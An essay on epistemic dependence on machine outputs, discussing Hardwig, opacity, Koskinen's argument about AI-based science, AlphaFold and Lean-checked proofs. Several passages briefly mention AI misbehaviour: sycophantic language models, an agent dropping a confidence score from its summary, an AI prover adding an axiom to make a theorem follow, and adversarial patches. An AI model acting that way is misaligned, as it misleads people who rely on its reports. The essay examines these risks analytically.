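# Epistemic dependence on machine outputs and the role of human assurance

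## What it means to depend on an analysis you cannot do

Epistemic dependence means believing something on grounds that another person or a machine holds and the believer does not. A patient who takes a drug on a physician's advice depends on the physician, who depends in turn on the people who ran the trials. Computers have replaced people at many points in such chains. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) notes that many people treat generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) as an authority for jobs such as summarising patient consultations, programming and assessing job applications. People could redo most of that work but choose not to. A machine output is a result, such as a classification, forecast, proof or answer, as a computer system delivers it. Such an output can also come from an analysis that no person carried out and perhaps none could. Somebody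 still has to decide whether to act on it, and will often look for human assurance, which is an answerable statement by a person or institution that others can rely on some specified thing about the output.

The familiar case of dependence is testimony, which in philosophy means any telling, not just the kind given in court. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* examines what reason a hearer has to take a speaker's word, given that speakers can lie, make mistakes and express themselves badly. The question is harder when the speaker is an expert, who can assess the evidence in a field, and the hearer is a layperson, who cannot. Almost everyone is a layperson in almost every field. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) distinguishes being an expert, which requires crossing an absolute threshold, from being an authority for a particular person, which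 requires being much better placed than that person and prepared to help. A nursing student can be an authority for a neighbour without being an expert. Deferring to a source means adopting its answer because that source gave it.

### Hardwig's argument for deferring

Hardwig (1985) begins *Epistemic Dependence* with a list of things he believes without having the evidence for them: that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding, and that his irregular heartbeat is of a particular type. He can imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them.

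Hardwig considers an expert, A, who has evidence for a proposition p, and a layperson, B, who has none. B may still have good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p, and Hardwig claims that this is enough to make B's own belief in p rational. He maintains this even if B has not done the inquiry, could never learn to do it, cannot judge the merits of A's evidence and may not understand it. Hardwig says he is in this position with relativity theory, having struggled unsuccessfully with freshman calculus. He argues that if rational belief required holding the evidence oneself, people's beliefs would become less rational as their culture learned more, because people in any complex culture collectively know far more that bears on one person's beliefs than that person could ever find out.

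On this account, B has evidence about A. Hardwig holds that this evidence supports the claim that A has made the necessary inquiry, but denies that it supports p itself. He points out that the case for p gets no stronger when B learns that A has the evidence. B may also believe C, who vouches for A, but such a chain of appeals to authority is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence for p. Most epistemologists count testimony as a source of evidence, so they would probably object that a good reason to think an expert has evidence for p is itself evidence for p. Hardwig anticipates this objection in a footnote and disagrees with it, but adds that most of his argument needs only the weaker claim that B's reasons depend logically on A's.

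Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself, though he expects many readers to dislike this conclusion. Kant, by contrast, made thinking for oneself a basic maxim for avoiding error. Hardwig argues that a layperson can learn enough to check the experts on a few questions, but nobody can do so on all of them. Anyone who tried would end up with beliefs that were "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested". Checking up on the expert doesn't restore independence either, since a patient who asks other physicians about a cardiologist is then relying on those physicians too. The layperson may raise objections, even devastating ones, but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether they are any good. He may therefore have to accept that his objection fails even though it still looks sound to him.

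Hardwig thinks a layperson can reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, is acting in bad faith, or is giving way to pressure from colleagues. Where the best experts disagree, the layperson should suspend belief or, if forced to choose, admit that the choice has no rational basis. Even a layperson who defers properly can end up with a false belief, because impostors exist and the best experts may be mistaken. Hardwig uses "expert" to mean someone who has conducted sustained and systematic inquiry, which makes error less likely but does not rule it out.

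Researchers depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is an early 1980s experiment at the Stanford Linear Accelerator on charmed particles, which are short-lived subatomic particles. The article had 99 authors. Making the equipment and improving the accelerator took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. Five groups then examined more than two million photographs and measured 300,000 events to isolate the 47 that mattered. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the article came about. None of them could have made the revisions to theory that the result might require, most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have built the apparatus. Hardwig offers two ways to describe this and leaves the reader to choose between them. Either a person can know something without having the evidence for it,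 or the community knows it and no single member does.

Philosophers speak of a division of epistemic labour, in which different people do different parts of finding out, checking and passing on knowledge. Koskinen (2023) reports in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that, for Sanford Goldberg, we depend on a wide network of people, including people we never meet, who "police" our epistemic communities, for instance by reviewing one another's work. Goldberg also holds that an instrument has no responsibilities but the people who produce it do, so a physicist who uses a detector without understanding it depends on its designers.

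### What changes when a machine does the analysis

Hardwig's chain ran from evidence to expert to layperson. Suppose a hospital uses a neural network, a program whose internal numbers, or weights, were adjusted in training until its answers fit a large set of examples. The network predicts from a heart scan that a patient will have a stroke within five years, but no cardiologist can tell what in the scan the prediction is based on. When a cardiologist passes the prediction on, the patient has good reasons to believe her. She has good reasons to believe it too, but her reasons are about the network, such as how often its earlier predictions came true, who built it and who tested it. As for this scan, she is in much the same position as the patient. The engineers cannot supply the missing evidence either, because they know how they trained the network but not what in the scan points to a stroke.

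This chain is unsound by Hardwig's own rule, because nobody at the end of it has the evidence for p. To rescue it, we have to accept the objection he resisted and count the network's record as evidence for p. That seems better, because otherwise no run of successes could support acting on the next prediction. But the cardiologist's medical training then adds to the assurance she can give only so far as it helps her judge the evidence about the network, or notice that this patient is unlike the ones in the tests. Philosophers dispute whether people can still trust one another through a chain that includes such a network, and Koskinen doubts that current theories can explain how they could.

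The physics collaboration resembles the stroke case in that none of its members understood the whole experiment. Humphreys (2009) notes the parallel in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* but argues that the opacity has a very different source. The collaboration's members had divided the work among themselves, so a sceptic could have asked each group to justify its part. A sceptic could not find the reasons behind the stroke prediction this way.

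The cardiologist most needs to know the network's reliability, which is the share of its outputs that are correct for a given kind of case and given conditions of use. People estimate the reliability of machines all the time. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* gives the example of a washing machine whose display consistently underestimates the time left in its cycle. The displayed time is a sort of testimony, and the owner soon learns to allow for the error because she sees the cycle end several times a week. But it takes five years to find out whether a stroke prediction was correct, and for some outputs no one ever learns the right answer.

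An accuracy percentage can also conceal how serious an algorithm's errors are. Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* discusses the view that a high frequency of accurate outputs indicates a reliable algorithm, along with Humphreys's objection that egregious errors count separately, however rare they are. Two networks might each be right on 99 scans in 100, with one slightly wrong on the remaining scan and the other absurdly wrong. They are equally reliable if reliability is the share of accurate outputs, but anyone about to vouch for one of them would want to know which kind of error it made.

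### Three senses of "beyond human analysis"

Calling an output "beyond human analysis" can mean any of three things, and writers who use the phrase should specify which one they mean.

People who say they cannot do an analysis may mean that it is too long to go through, even though each step is clear enough. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes an example. The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers, and the claimed proof came out in November 2026 as 17 million lines of computer code with no paper.

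An analysis you cannot do may be one that is too opaque to reconstruct. Koskinen recounts that researchers designed a small, round, psychedelic-looking patch to confuse image classifiers. Anyone who printed it and placed it in a scene could make a classifier label the photograph a toaster, whatever else was in view. It is not entirely clear why this works. Duede (2022) points out in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that anyone with access to such a network can read all its weights, but people cannot interpret them in terms of the things in the picture.

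Or they may mean that the machine is more accurate than people can be. The strongest chess programs beat every human player, so a grandmaster's doubts about a move one of them recommends are weak evidence against it, even though the move is short and she can study it for as long as she likes. Humphreys wrote in 2009 that a growing number of scientific fields had non-human authorities superior to people.

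These conditions often occur together but need not. The classifier that mislabels photographs as toasters is opaque but, on those photographs, much less accurate than a child. The conditions also call for different responses. If the analysis is too long, another machine can check the steps. If it is opaque, research into the network's workings may help, and Duede adds that opacity ceases to matter wherever someone can verify the output independently. If the machine is more accurate than the experts, their judgment is no longer a good test of its output, because when an expert and the machine disagree, the expert is probably wrong.

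### Epistemic opacity and the pocket calculator

Humphreys gave the standard definition of epistemic opacity. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly those that bear on whether its result is justified. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Ordinary opacity varies from person to person and can be removed by learning. A car engine, for example, is opaque to a driver but not to a mechanic, and the driver could learn how it works. Training would not enable anyone to follow a large computer simulation step by step, because the computations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce.

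Humphreys dates the change to the mid-1940s, when researchers first ran Monte Carlo methods, which estimate a quantity by repeated random sampling, on electronic computers. Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, recalls that physicists used some Monte Carlo simulations even though they were inscrutable in practice. Opacity alone, then, has never been a sufficient reason to reject a result. If it were, we would have to reject the results of most advanced computational systems now in use, since Schmidt and Blatt (2026) find that most of them fit Humphreys's definition.

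Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that Humphreys's definition never settles which elements of a process are relevant. A scientist may well know all the elements if they are a few large parts of a simulation, but if they are single additions, it is doubtful that each one matters. Beisbart considers calling a process opaque when nobody can check its correctness by hand, but he finds this too narrow. He imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who has checked every computation in a simulation and knows that the steps are right. She may still not grasp how they connect, or be able to work out what would have happened if one of them had gone differently. One of Beisbart's real cases is a British climate model that predicted that average sea level would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Even people who know the model well would find it extremely difficult to infer how that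 figure would change if the model treated clouds differently.

Beisbart therefore proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it hard to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This matters in practice to anyone seeking assurance, because Susan could vouch that the computation is correct without being able to vouch that she understands the result.

A pocket calculator is opaque to nearly everyone who owns one, if Humphreys's definition is taken literally, since few people could describe its circuits. This causes little worry, partly because opacity comes in degrees, as San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, and the calculator's is slight. The other reason, on Duede's account of computed arithmetic, is that people know what procedure the machine carries out, what principles make it correct and when those principles apply, and they could do the same sum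 on paper, more slowly. Duede extends this defence to large simulations. Nobody can retrace the run, but specialists can examine and justify the equations and numerical methods behind it.

People can rely on some instruments with even less understanding than that. Galileo kept improving his telescopes when nobody could explain how a lens magnifies. According to Duede, a telescope works by a physical process that behaves the same way every time, so astronomers could learn by trial the limits within which it was dependable.

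A trained neural network has neither kind of backing. It lacks the fixed physical link between the world and its output that a telescope has. Its arithmetic is as plain as the calculator's, passing weighted sums from one layer to the next, but nobody knows what general rules, if any, those sums implement. So nobody can work out from principles which inputs it will get wrong. A person with unlimited time could reproduce the stroke prediction correctly with pen and paper and still not know whether the patient was in danger.

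## Identifying who and what is being relied on

A cardiologist who passes on a neural network's stroke prediction relies on the network, the people who chose its training scans, the people who recorded which of those patients later had strokes, and the people who decided that her hospital's scanner takes similar enough pictures. Until she has listed the people and things she relies on, she does not know whom to ask about each one.

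In *Why Are Human Epistemic Agents Not Displaced in Machine Learning Scientific Inquiries?*, Styger, de Heer Kloots and colleagues (2026) recommend mapping everyone and everything involved in producing an output, not just the algorithm's results. They borrow a checklist from the philosopher of science Hasok Chang, which includes who carries out an activity, what that person must be able to do, what choices they make, and who judges the results by what criteria. They also claim that people cannot hand over the creation, testing and interpretation of machine learning outputs to machine learning itself. That claim now looks too strong. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) point out that AI systems already generate hypotheses, run analyses and write papers, so a map made today may include machines in several of these roles.

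### The links behind one protein structure

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines which drugs can attach to it. AlphaFold2, a neural network from DeepMind, predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids. Suppose a biologist wants to know whether a protein has a pocket that a drug could fit into, and no laboratory has worked out the protein's structure. She looks up AlphaFold2's prediction, sees a pocket and describes it in an article. A chemist reads the article and starts designing molecules to fill the pocket. Five links connect the biologist's question to the chemist's belief: data, training, output, interpretation and transmission.

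The data came largely from laboratories that had worked out the structures of other proteins, often by firing X-rays at crystals, and deposited them in a public archive called the Protein Data Bank. Each entry lists its depositors, so users know whom to ask about it. Song (2026) argues that the reliability of AlphaFold's predictions comes from ties like this to other scientific products and communities, not merely from a match between prediction and object.

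DeepMind's developers can explain how they designed the network and which structures they trained it on, but not which regularities it picked up. Outsiders can check the developers' account only if they have access to the program. According to *Scientific slop*, DeepMind at first restricted access to a later version, AlphaFold 3, and released the code only after pressure from researchers.

The output is a set of positions for the protein's atoms, with a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each amino acid. A crystallographer who vouches for a structure can point to the measurements that support it, but nobody can do that for the predicted structure. The confidence score helps, but the same network produces it, so a user needs separate evidence that high scores correspond to correct positions.

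The pocket in the predicted structure is more or less AlphaFold2's result, but the biologist herself has to answer for the interpretation that a drug could fit there. AlphaFold2 predicts the protein without any drug attached, and many proteins change shape when something binds to them.

Transmission involves the article, its reviewers, the journal and anyone who repeats the finding. Qualifications are easily lost at this stage. Lee (2026), in *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, warns that scientists have a history of taking markers of credibility out of context and using them for unsuitable purposes. Lee is writing about AI tools that evaluate research, but people could misuse confidence scores in the same way. A high score means that a stretch of the chain is probably in the right place, but a hurried reader could think it means the drug will probably work.

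It helps to ask, at each link, who can explain what happened there and who would have to take the blame if it went wrong. For four of the links, the same people can do both. For the output, DeepMind might accept the blame, but no one, including DeepMind, could explain what happened.

### Koskinen's argument

Koskinen thinks this gap undermines the usual philosophical account of how scientists can depend on one another. Her argument has four premises.

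1. Researchers depend on colleagues whose work they lack the expertise to check, and science manages this through trust between people who can answer for what they do.
2. AI systems cannot answer for what they do, so researchers can rely on them but cannot trust them.
3. When an AI system is essentially opaque, no person can fully answer for what it has picked up either.
4. Researchers now depend on essentially opaque AI systems to justify their results.

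She concludes that the accepted social epistemology of science, the theory of how scientists know things together, does not cover science based on AI.

Koskinen calls the first premise the "necessary trust view" and reports that most philosophers in the field accept it. It depends on Annette Baier's distinction between trusting a person, who can betray you, and merely relying on something, which can only disappoint you. A researcher who uses a colleague's measurements needs the colleague to be honest as well as skilled. Colleagues also make value judgments on each other's behalf. For example, whoever sorts borderline tumours for a study has to decide whether missing a cancer is worse than raising a false alarm, and the rest of the team has to trust that this decision was acceptable. Scientists expect one another to document their work so that other experts could check it, so their trust is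 not blind, but those who don't do the checking still have to trust whoever does.

Instruments fit easily into this picture if, as Goldberg holds, their users depend on the designers. As Koskinen reconstructs the accepted rule, scientists may rely on an instrument that is opaque to them as long as someone trustworthy understands it and takes responsibility for it. Relying on an essentially opaque AI system breaks this rule, because its developers do not fully understand it either. They made some of the choices that shape its outputs, but others emerged in training, and nobody can vouch for those.

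Koskinen's conclusion is about a theory, and she does not tell scientists to stop using AI. She also accepts Duede's exception for outputs that people confirm independently. If the biologist's own laboratory then determined the protein's structure, nobody would need to answer for AlphaFold2's prediction. The exception does not cover the chemist, whose only evidence is a prediction.

### Are human experts any less opaque?

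Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, objects that the argument proves too much. He imagines a neuroradiologist who is asked to justify diagnosing Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She points to plaques in a certain region, her training on thousands of scans, and the high accuracy of her earlier diagnoses. She cannot be certain that the plaques led her to the diagnosis, because people have limited insight into their own minds. Nobody could trust any scientist if trust required a complete account of the process that produced a conclusion. Without that requirement, a network with comparable support should qualify for trust too.

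Peters thinks developers can often provide that support. Some programs highlight the parts of an image that seem to have mattered most to a network's answer. Developers can test such an explanation by masking the highlighted parts to see whether the network's performance drops, or by comparing it with other programs' explanations. No single method is foolproof, but Peters thinks several together can justify considerable confidence, and that trust comes in degrees anyway. He also worries that Koskinen's view could let developers disclaim responsibility for a system by pleading that it is opaque.

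In a rejoinder that Peters quotes, Koskinen answers the last point by separating kinds of responsibility, arguing that developers are morally, and in some cases legally, responsible for releasing tools for which they cannot take informed epistemic responsibility. A company that accepts liability has a reason to test its product carefully, but someone seeking assurance cannot infer from the liability that anybody there knows why a given output is correct.

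Koskinen already considered the comparison with human minds in her original article. She says science copes with opaque minds by requiring a public justification that does not depend on how the scientist arrived at the claim. Historians, for instance, do not accept recollections as evidence without question, because they know how memory fails.

Other doctors can see the plaques in the neuroradiologist's scan, and they have independent grounds for connecting plaques with Alzheimer's, so it hardly matters whether the plaques actually led her to her conclusion. A highlighted patch on a network's scan is a comparable reason only if doctors already know that the patch means something. Sometimes they do, and then Peters is right that the network is no worse off than the radiologist. But if a network predicts strokes from a feature no cardiologist has noticed, the highlighting shows where that feature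 is but not whether it has anything to do with strokes. Duede similarly notes that these methods estimate how the output would change if the input were slightly different, so people still have to infer what the network was responding to, whereas nobody assesses an expert's reasons by estimating how she would have answered a different question.

### Ortmann's reply and how far it reaches

In *Of Opaque Oracles*, Ortmann (2025) denies that relying on an opaque system requires anyone to answer for how it works. His counterexample is AlphaFold2, which had passed a blind test against structures that laboratories had determined but not yet published. On his account, what matters is whether empirical evaluations have compellingly established that the system is reliable in the given context, and whether trustworthy people carried out those evaluations adequately.

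On Ortmann's account, the chemist still has to trust people, but those people are now the testers. They must not have leaked the answers or quietly dropped the failures, and they can meet that standard without knowing how the network works. He and Koskinen therefore disagree less than their titles suggest, since both want someone to be accountable. Koskinen wants someone who can answer for what the network learned, while Ortmann is content with someone who can answer for how well it performed.

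Ortmann seems right about protein structures. Laboratories can determine a structure without using the network, and testers can measure how far each predicted atom is from its true position. That measurement involves few value judgments. It would be odd to tell the chemist to ignore the network's excellent record on such a test because nobody can explain it.

The reply is weaker where these conditions are missing, and it depends heavily on the words "for the context in question". Duede explains that developers usually test a network on examples drawn from the same source as its training data, and that several networks with equally good scores on such a test can behave very differently in use. Unusual cases are also much more common in many real settings than they would be under a bell curve, so a large test set may still contain few of the ones that matter. Duede concludes that test results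 alone cannot justify belief in a network's reliability. Ortmann can answer that a test covers only its own context, but someone must still judge whether the next case belongs to that context, which is harder when nobody knows what the network is responding to. The biologist can be fairly confident that her protein belongs if it resembles many in the archive, but she is guessing if it resembles none of them.

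Users may not notice when a network's output is wrong. *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science* (Rathkopf, 2025) describes a type of error, distinctive of generative AI, in which the output is incorrect but superficially plausible. For example, a network can produce an incorrect structure that looks as much like a protein as the correct one does.

Value judgments raise a different problem. Suppose testers report that a network sorts tumours correctly 95 times in 100. They can also count missed cancers and false alarms separately, so that doctors can decide whether the balance is acceptable. This addresses Koskinen's worry about hidden choices, but only for the errors that somebody thought to count. If the network misses more cancers in younger patients and the testers never looked at age, its outputs contain a trade-off that nobody has approved. Protein structures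 raise few such questions, which makes AlphaFold2 an unusually favourable example. Testers of the stroke network would need years of follow-up before they could satisfy Ortmann's conditions.

Even a reliable prediction may not achieve everything science aims for. Zakharova argues in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) that AlphaFold's predictions count as scientific knowledge, although nobody has tested most of them individually or can state the principles behind them. For Zakharova, it is enough that they are trustworthy and play the right part in the collective work of science, even if no individual has the knowledge. Heidari and Mohseni respond to Ortmann that reliability may be enough for knowledge but that science also aims at understanding. When a scientist depends on a human expert, someone in the community has that understanding, and others can question that person. Heidari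 and Mohseni would still let people use a treatment that works but that nobody understands, as doctors did with general anaesthesia for more than a century, provided that the scientific record labels it as verified but not yet understood. The same label would suit the chemist's pocket once someone has verified it. But without understanding, if the molecules then fail to bind, no one will be able to work out from the network where the prediction went wrong.

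### Instrument, testifier, expert or something new

Before relying on a thermometer, people ask when it was last calibrated and over what range it works, whereas they ask whether a witness was in a position to see and has any reason to lie. So it makes a practical difference whether an AI system is more like a thermometer or a witness.

Treating the system as an instrument means asking how reliable it has been, under what conditions it works, and why its readings follow the facts. We have good answers to all three questions for a Geiger counter. A radioactive particle enters a tube of gas and knocks an electron loose, which frees more electrons in a cascade until there is a measurable charge. Duede points out that this happens as a matter of physical necessity as long as the voltage is high enough. For a neural network, unlike a Geiger counter or a telescope, we have only its record. The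 questions still apply, but we have to answer them by testing the network in the conditions where people will use it.

Duede also considers whether scientists could trust a network as they trust an expert. Under Hardwig's rule, a physicist may accept a theorem on a mathematician's good reputation only because there is a proof that someone competent can examine. Duede grants, for the sake of argument, that a network has reasons for its outputs, but nobody can examine them, so its reputation is not backed by reasoning that can be checked. Anyone offered an AI system as an expert should therefore ask for its reasoning in a form that a human specialist can assess. If there is none, comparing the system to an expert gives no reason to trust it beyond its test record.

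Duede nevertheless thinks that scientists can be justified in relying on neural networks, though the justification would be of a new kind. Its most promising source is research that experiments on a network much as scientists experiment on nature, by changing something and observing what happens, but in 2022 Duede considered these methods not yet robust. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, suggest that AI may be a novel case in which "instrument" and "expert" do not exclude each other. They understand the analogy with experts as meant only to show that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. This is compatible with much of Duede's argument. Neither the grounds for relying on instruments nor those for relying on experts apply fully to AI, but a user can ask the questions associated with both and see which can be answered.

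Language models raise a further problem because they produce text. Suppose the biologist asks a chatbot whether anyone has already tried to develop a drug against her protein, and it answers that nobody has. In *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, Freiman (2023) argues that the belief she then forms fits neither theories of knowledge from instruments nor theories of testimony. The first cover devices such as a fuel gauge or the green light on a phone charger, and focus on whether the device is reliable and whether the user can read it. They largely leave out what a sentence claims and where the claim came from. Theories of testimony do cover the claim, but they assume a human speaker with a moral character. Freiman proposes a third category, "technology-based beliefs", which takes account of both the non-human source and what it states. The biologist would then consider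 the chatbot's general accuracy and also whether it searched any registers of drug trials for this answer, which ones, and how recent they were.

Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, doubts that new or revised concepts help much with the questions people face, such as when to rely on an AI system and which of two systems to believe. Bell suggests treating the AI as if it were a human testifier, while remembering that this is only a model. Scientists use models in the same way. Following the philosopher Mary Hesse, Bell treats the comparison as an analogy, so a conclusion about human testifiers carries over only if the machine shares the features the conclusion depends on. Bell sees work by Amber Ross as an example of this method. In *AI and the expert* (Ross, 2022), Ross argues that a layperson's relation to an expert could serve as a blueprint for the ethical use of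 some opaque AI.

We can apply this method to the biologist's chatbot. If two people told her that nobody had developed such a drug, their agreement would be good evidence only if they had got their information from different places. Two chatbots may well have learned from much the same text, so a second chatbot's agreement may not strengthen her case. *Evidence-based AI* warns that fluency is an unreliable proxy for truth, so she cannot treat a confident, detailed answer as a sign of knowledge either. Bell mentions sycophancy as another complication, because a language model may tell users what they seem to want to hear. The biologist should therefore ask her question without revealing which answer she hopes for.

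Bell's proposal is more useful than Freiman's to someone with a decision to make, because it immediately gives her a long list of questions. But to use it, she must know which differences between people and machines matter, and she can only learn that from research on the machines. Freiman's category is a useful reminder to consult that research.

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that an AI system cannot be an expert, however accurate its predictions, because expertise requires intellectual abilities and a relation to understanding that AI systems lack. But when a person successfully makes such a system part of their work, the two can form a hybrid agent, which can be both an expert and an authority. Any trust or duty to defer then concerns the person and system together.

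On this view, the evidence should be about the pair. A hospital that knows only how often its network is right does not know how often its cardiologists are right when they use it, since they may override correct predictions or accept wrong ones. The hospital should also check whether the person and the system have really combined. Koskinen discusses a similar proposal by Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard, who require the human partner to be able to respond if something goes wrong. She replies that a scientist would probably notice if a classifier labelled a seagull as a toaster, but might well miss a less obvious error that was just as serious. The philosopher Andy Clark drops the requirement, arguing that people do not monitor their own memory either. Koskinen answers that scientists do not accept the outputs of opaque systems as automatically as they accept their own memories.

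Her reply is a problem for Ferrario and colleagues in the cases where people most want a machine's help. If the machine is much more accurate than its user, the user cannot catch most of its mistakes, and the pair's success comes almost entirely from the machine. Calling the pair an expert would then give the user credit for results they contributed little to. The user may still contribute a great deal in other ways, for instance by choosing the right question or recognising a patient the network was not meant for. Someone deciding whether to rely on the pair should ask the user which of these things they do.

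### When everyone assumes that someone else has checked

The list of links can look complete and still fail. In the biologist's case, suppose one side of the pocket is a protein loop that AlphaFold2 gave a very low confidence score. The loop actually moves about, so most of the time there is no pocket.

The biologist knows that DeepMind tested AlphaFold2 thoroughly and assumes this covers her predicted structure. The reviewers see a standard tool in the methods section and assume she checked the confidence scores for the part that matters. The chemist assumes the reviewers would have objected to anything doubtful. Each can name someone they think is responsible for checking the structure, but DeepMind's testers had never seen this protein, and nobody asked the reviewers to open the file.

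This can happen without anyone being unusually careless. *In the room but not on the byline* notes that reviewers rarely re-run analyses and that editors cannot audit the raw data behind every submission. Familiarity with a tool probably makes matters worse, because people seldom inspect tools that usually work. One such tool is AlphaFold, which, according to *Scientific slop*, had become part of the infrastructure of biochemistry by 2025, built into graduate training and drug discovery.

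The biologist might give the whole job to an AI agent, a system that carries out a series of steps by itself, and ask it to fetch the structure, find the pockets and write a summary. If the agent left the score out of its summary, no person would have a chance to notice it. *Evidence-based AI* describes how a small early error in such a sequence can grow into a confident recommendation, while the sequence makes it hard to see where the uncertainty came in.

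A better list would record, for each link, who is responsible, what somebody checked and on which material. "DeepMind tested the system" would then become "testers compared predictions for other proteins with laboratory structures", which shows that no one has examined this pocket. The chemist could fill that gap by asking the biologist for the scores of the dozen or so amino acids around the pocket. This would take a few minutes and could save months of making molecules for a pocket that is rarely present.

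## Checking a machine's result directly: the case of mathematical proof

Suppose a computer reports that 8,633 is the product of 89 and 97. Anyone can confirm this by multiplying the two numbers, regardless of how the computer found them or how often it has been wrong before. The chemist who relied on AlphaFold2's pocket could not check it without a laboratory. Mathematicians can often check a machine's result directly, because a proof is supposed to contain everything a reader needs to check it. If a proof is too long to read, another program can check it, and that program can be far simpler than the one that found the proof.

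### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Lean, the one most popular with mathematicians, treats a statement as a type of object and a proof of it as an object of that type. For example, Lean stores a proof of "if n is even, then n² is even" as a function that takes a proof that a number is even and returns a proof that its square is even. Given a proof that 6 is even, the function returns a proof that 36 is even. A long formal proof contains many steps like this, and Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, checks each one by confirming that the input has the type the function requires and that the output has the type the author claimed. If the author had instead supplied a proof that 7 is odd, the types would not match and the kernel would reject the step.

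The kernel checks only the final version of a proof, so it doesn't matter who or what wrote it. An AI system may have made many bad guesses before it found steps that fit, but nobody needs to know how reliable the AI is. People who accept the result still have to trust the formal statement, the kernel and the axioms.

The kernel can confirm that some code proves a statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means. The kernel may also have a bug that makes it accept a false proof. Axioms are assumptions that Lean accepts without proof, and most mathematics in Lean uses the same three. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other, one lets a mathematician pick an element from any non-empty collection, and one lets equivalent objects count as the same object. Authors can add more, so a program that failed to prove a theorem could declare an axiom from which the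 theorem follows. Rute (2025), in a discussion among Lean users, estimated that every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

Lean's logic might be flawed too, though few mathematicians worry about this. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, cites Benjamin Werner's 1997 translation of a closely related logic into standard set theory plus some assumptions about very large infinite sets. Anyone who doubts Lean's logic would therefore have to doubt something close to the foundations mathematicians already use.

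### The four-colour theorem, Tymoczko and Burge

In 1976, mathematicians first had to decide whether to accept a major proof that relied on a computer. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match. They reduced the infinitely many possible maps to nearly 2,000 configurations, and a computer spent more than a thousand hours checking them, which was too much work for anyone to repeat by hand.

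Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem changed what mathematicians meant by a proof. Until then, they could survey a proof, meaning they could go through all of it and see that it works. Belief in the four-colour theorem depends partly on evidence that the program was correct and the computer ran it properly, which is the kind of evidence a physicist has about an instrument. Tymoczko concluded that mathematics had become partly empirical. He imagined Martian mathematicians who so admire a genius called Simon that they start to accept "Simon says" as a justification. He thought that people who appeal to a computer do much the same, but with better evidence that the computer is reliable.

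Tyler Burge replied in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998) that people are entitled to accept what an apparently rational source presents as true, unless they have reason to doubt it. They needn't first collect evidence about the source. A mathematician in the middle of a long proof relies on remembering the earlier steps correctly, but "my memory works" is not a premise of the proof. Similarly, Burge held that a computer has to work properly for anyone to learn the theorem from it, but that this needn't be part of their justification, so their knowledge can still be independent of experience.

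Burge's account is plausible for a calculator. For someone deciding whether to accept a proof written by AI, the important part is its exception for cases where people have reasons to doubt the source. One such reason is that Lean accepted a bogus disproof of a famous conjecture in July 2026. People who have reasons to doubt the source need the evidence about programs and computers that Tymoczko described, whatever philosophers call the resulting knowledge.

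Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in 2005 with the proof assistant Coq. Mathematicians could then trust Coq's kernel, which had already checked many unrelated proofs, instead of having to trust programs that Appel and Haken had written for one problem.

Until recently people had to write formal proofs by hand, which took so long that few tried. Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres, reports that the formal version of his proof took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. AI systems now do this work. In 2026 Anthropic produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

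### Buzzard's four questions and the Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI model, Claude, and published it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean code. He explained that he had released only code because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

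Eight days earlier Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published advice on his blog, Xena, about how to interpret such releases. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) sets out four questions to ask, especially when an AI system wrote the code:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem people have in mind?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code really prove that statement?
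4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

Buzzard illustrates the problem of matching a formal statement to the intended theorem with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem: if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c. This looks right but is false in Lean, which counts 0 as a natural number, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the statement as well formed, though nobody could prove it. A statement that is true but weaker than the intended theorem is more dangerous, because it may have a valid proof.

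Checking that a formal statement matches the intended theorem can be hard work. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what the formal statement means, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked all the important ones. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's code proves it. The proof counts as evidence because a mistake in defining one of the groups would probably leave a real group off the list and make the statement false.

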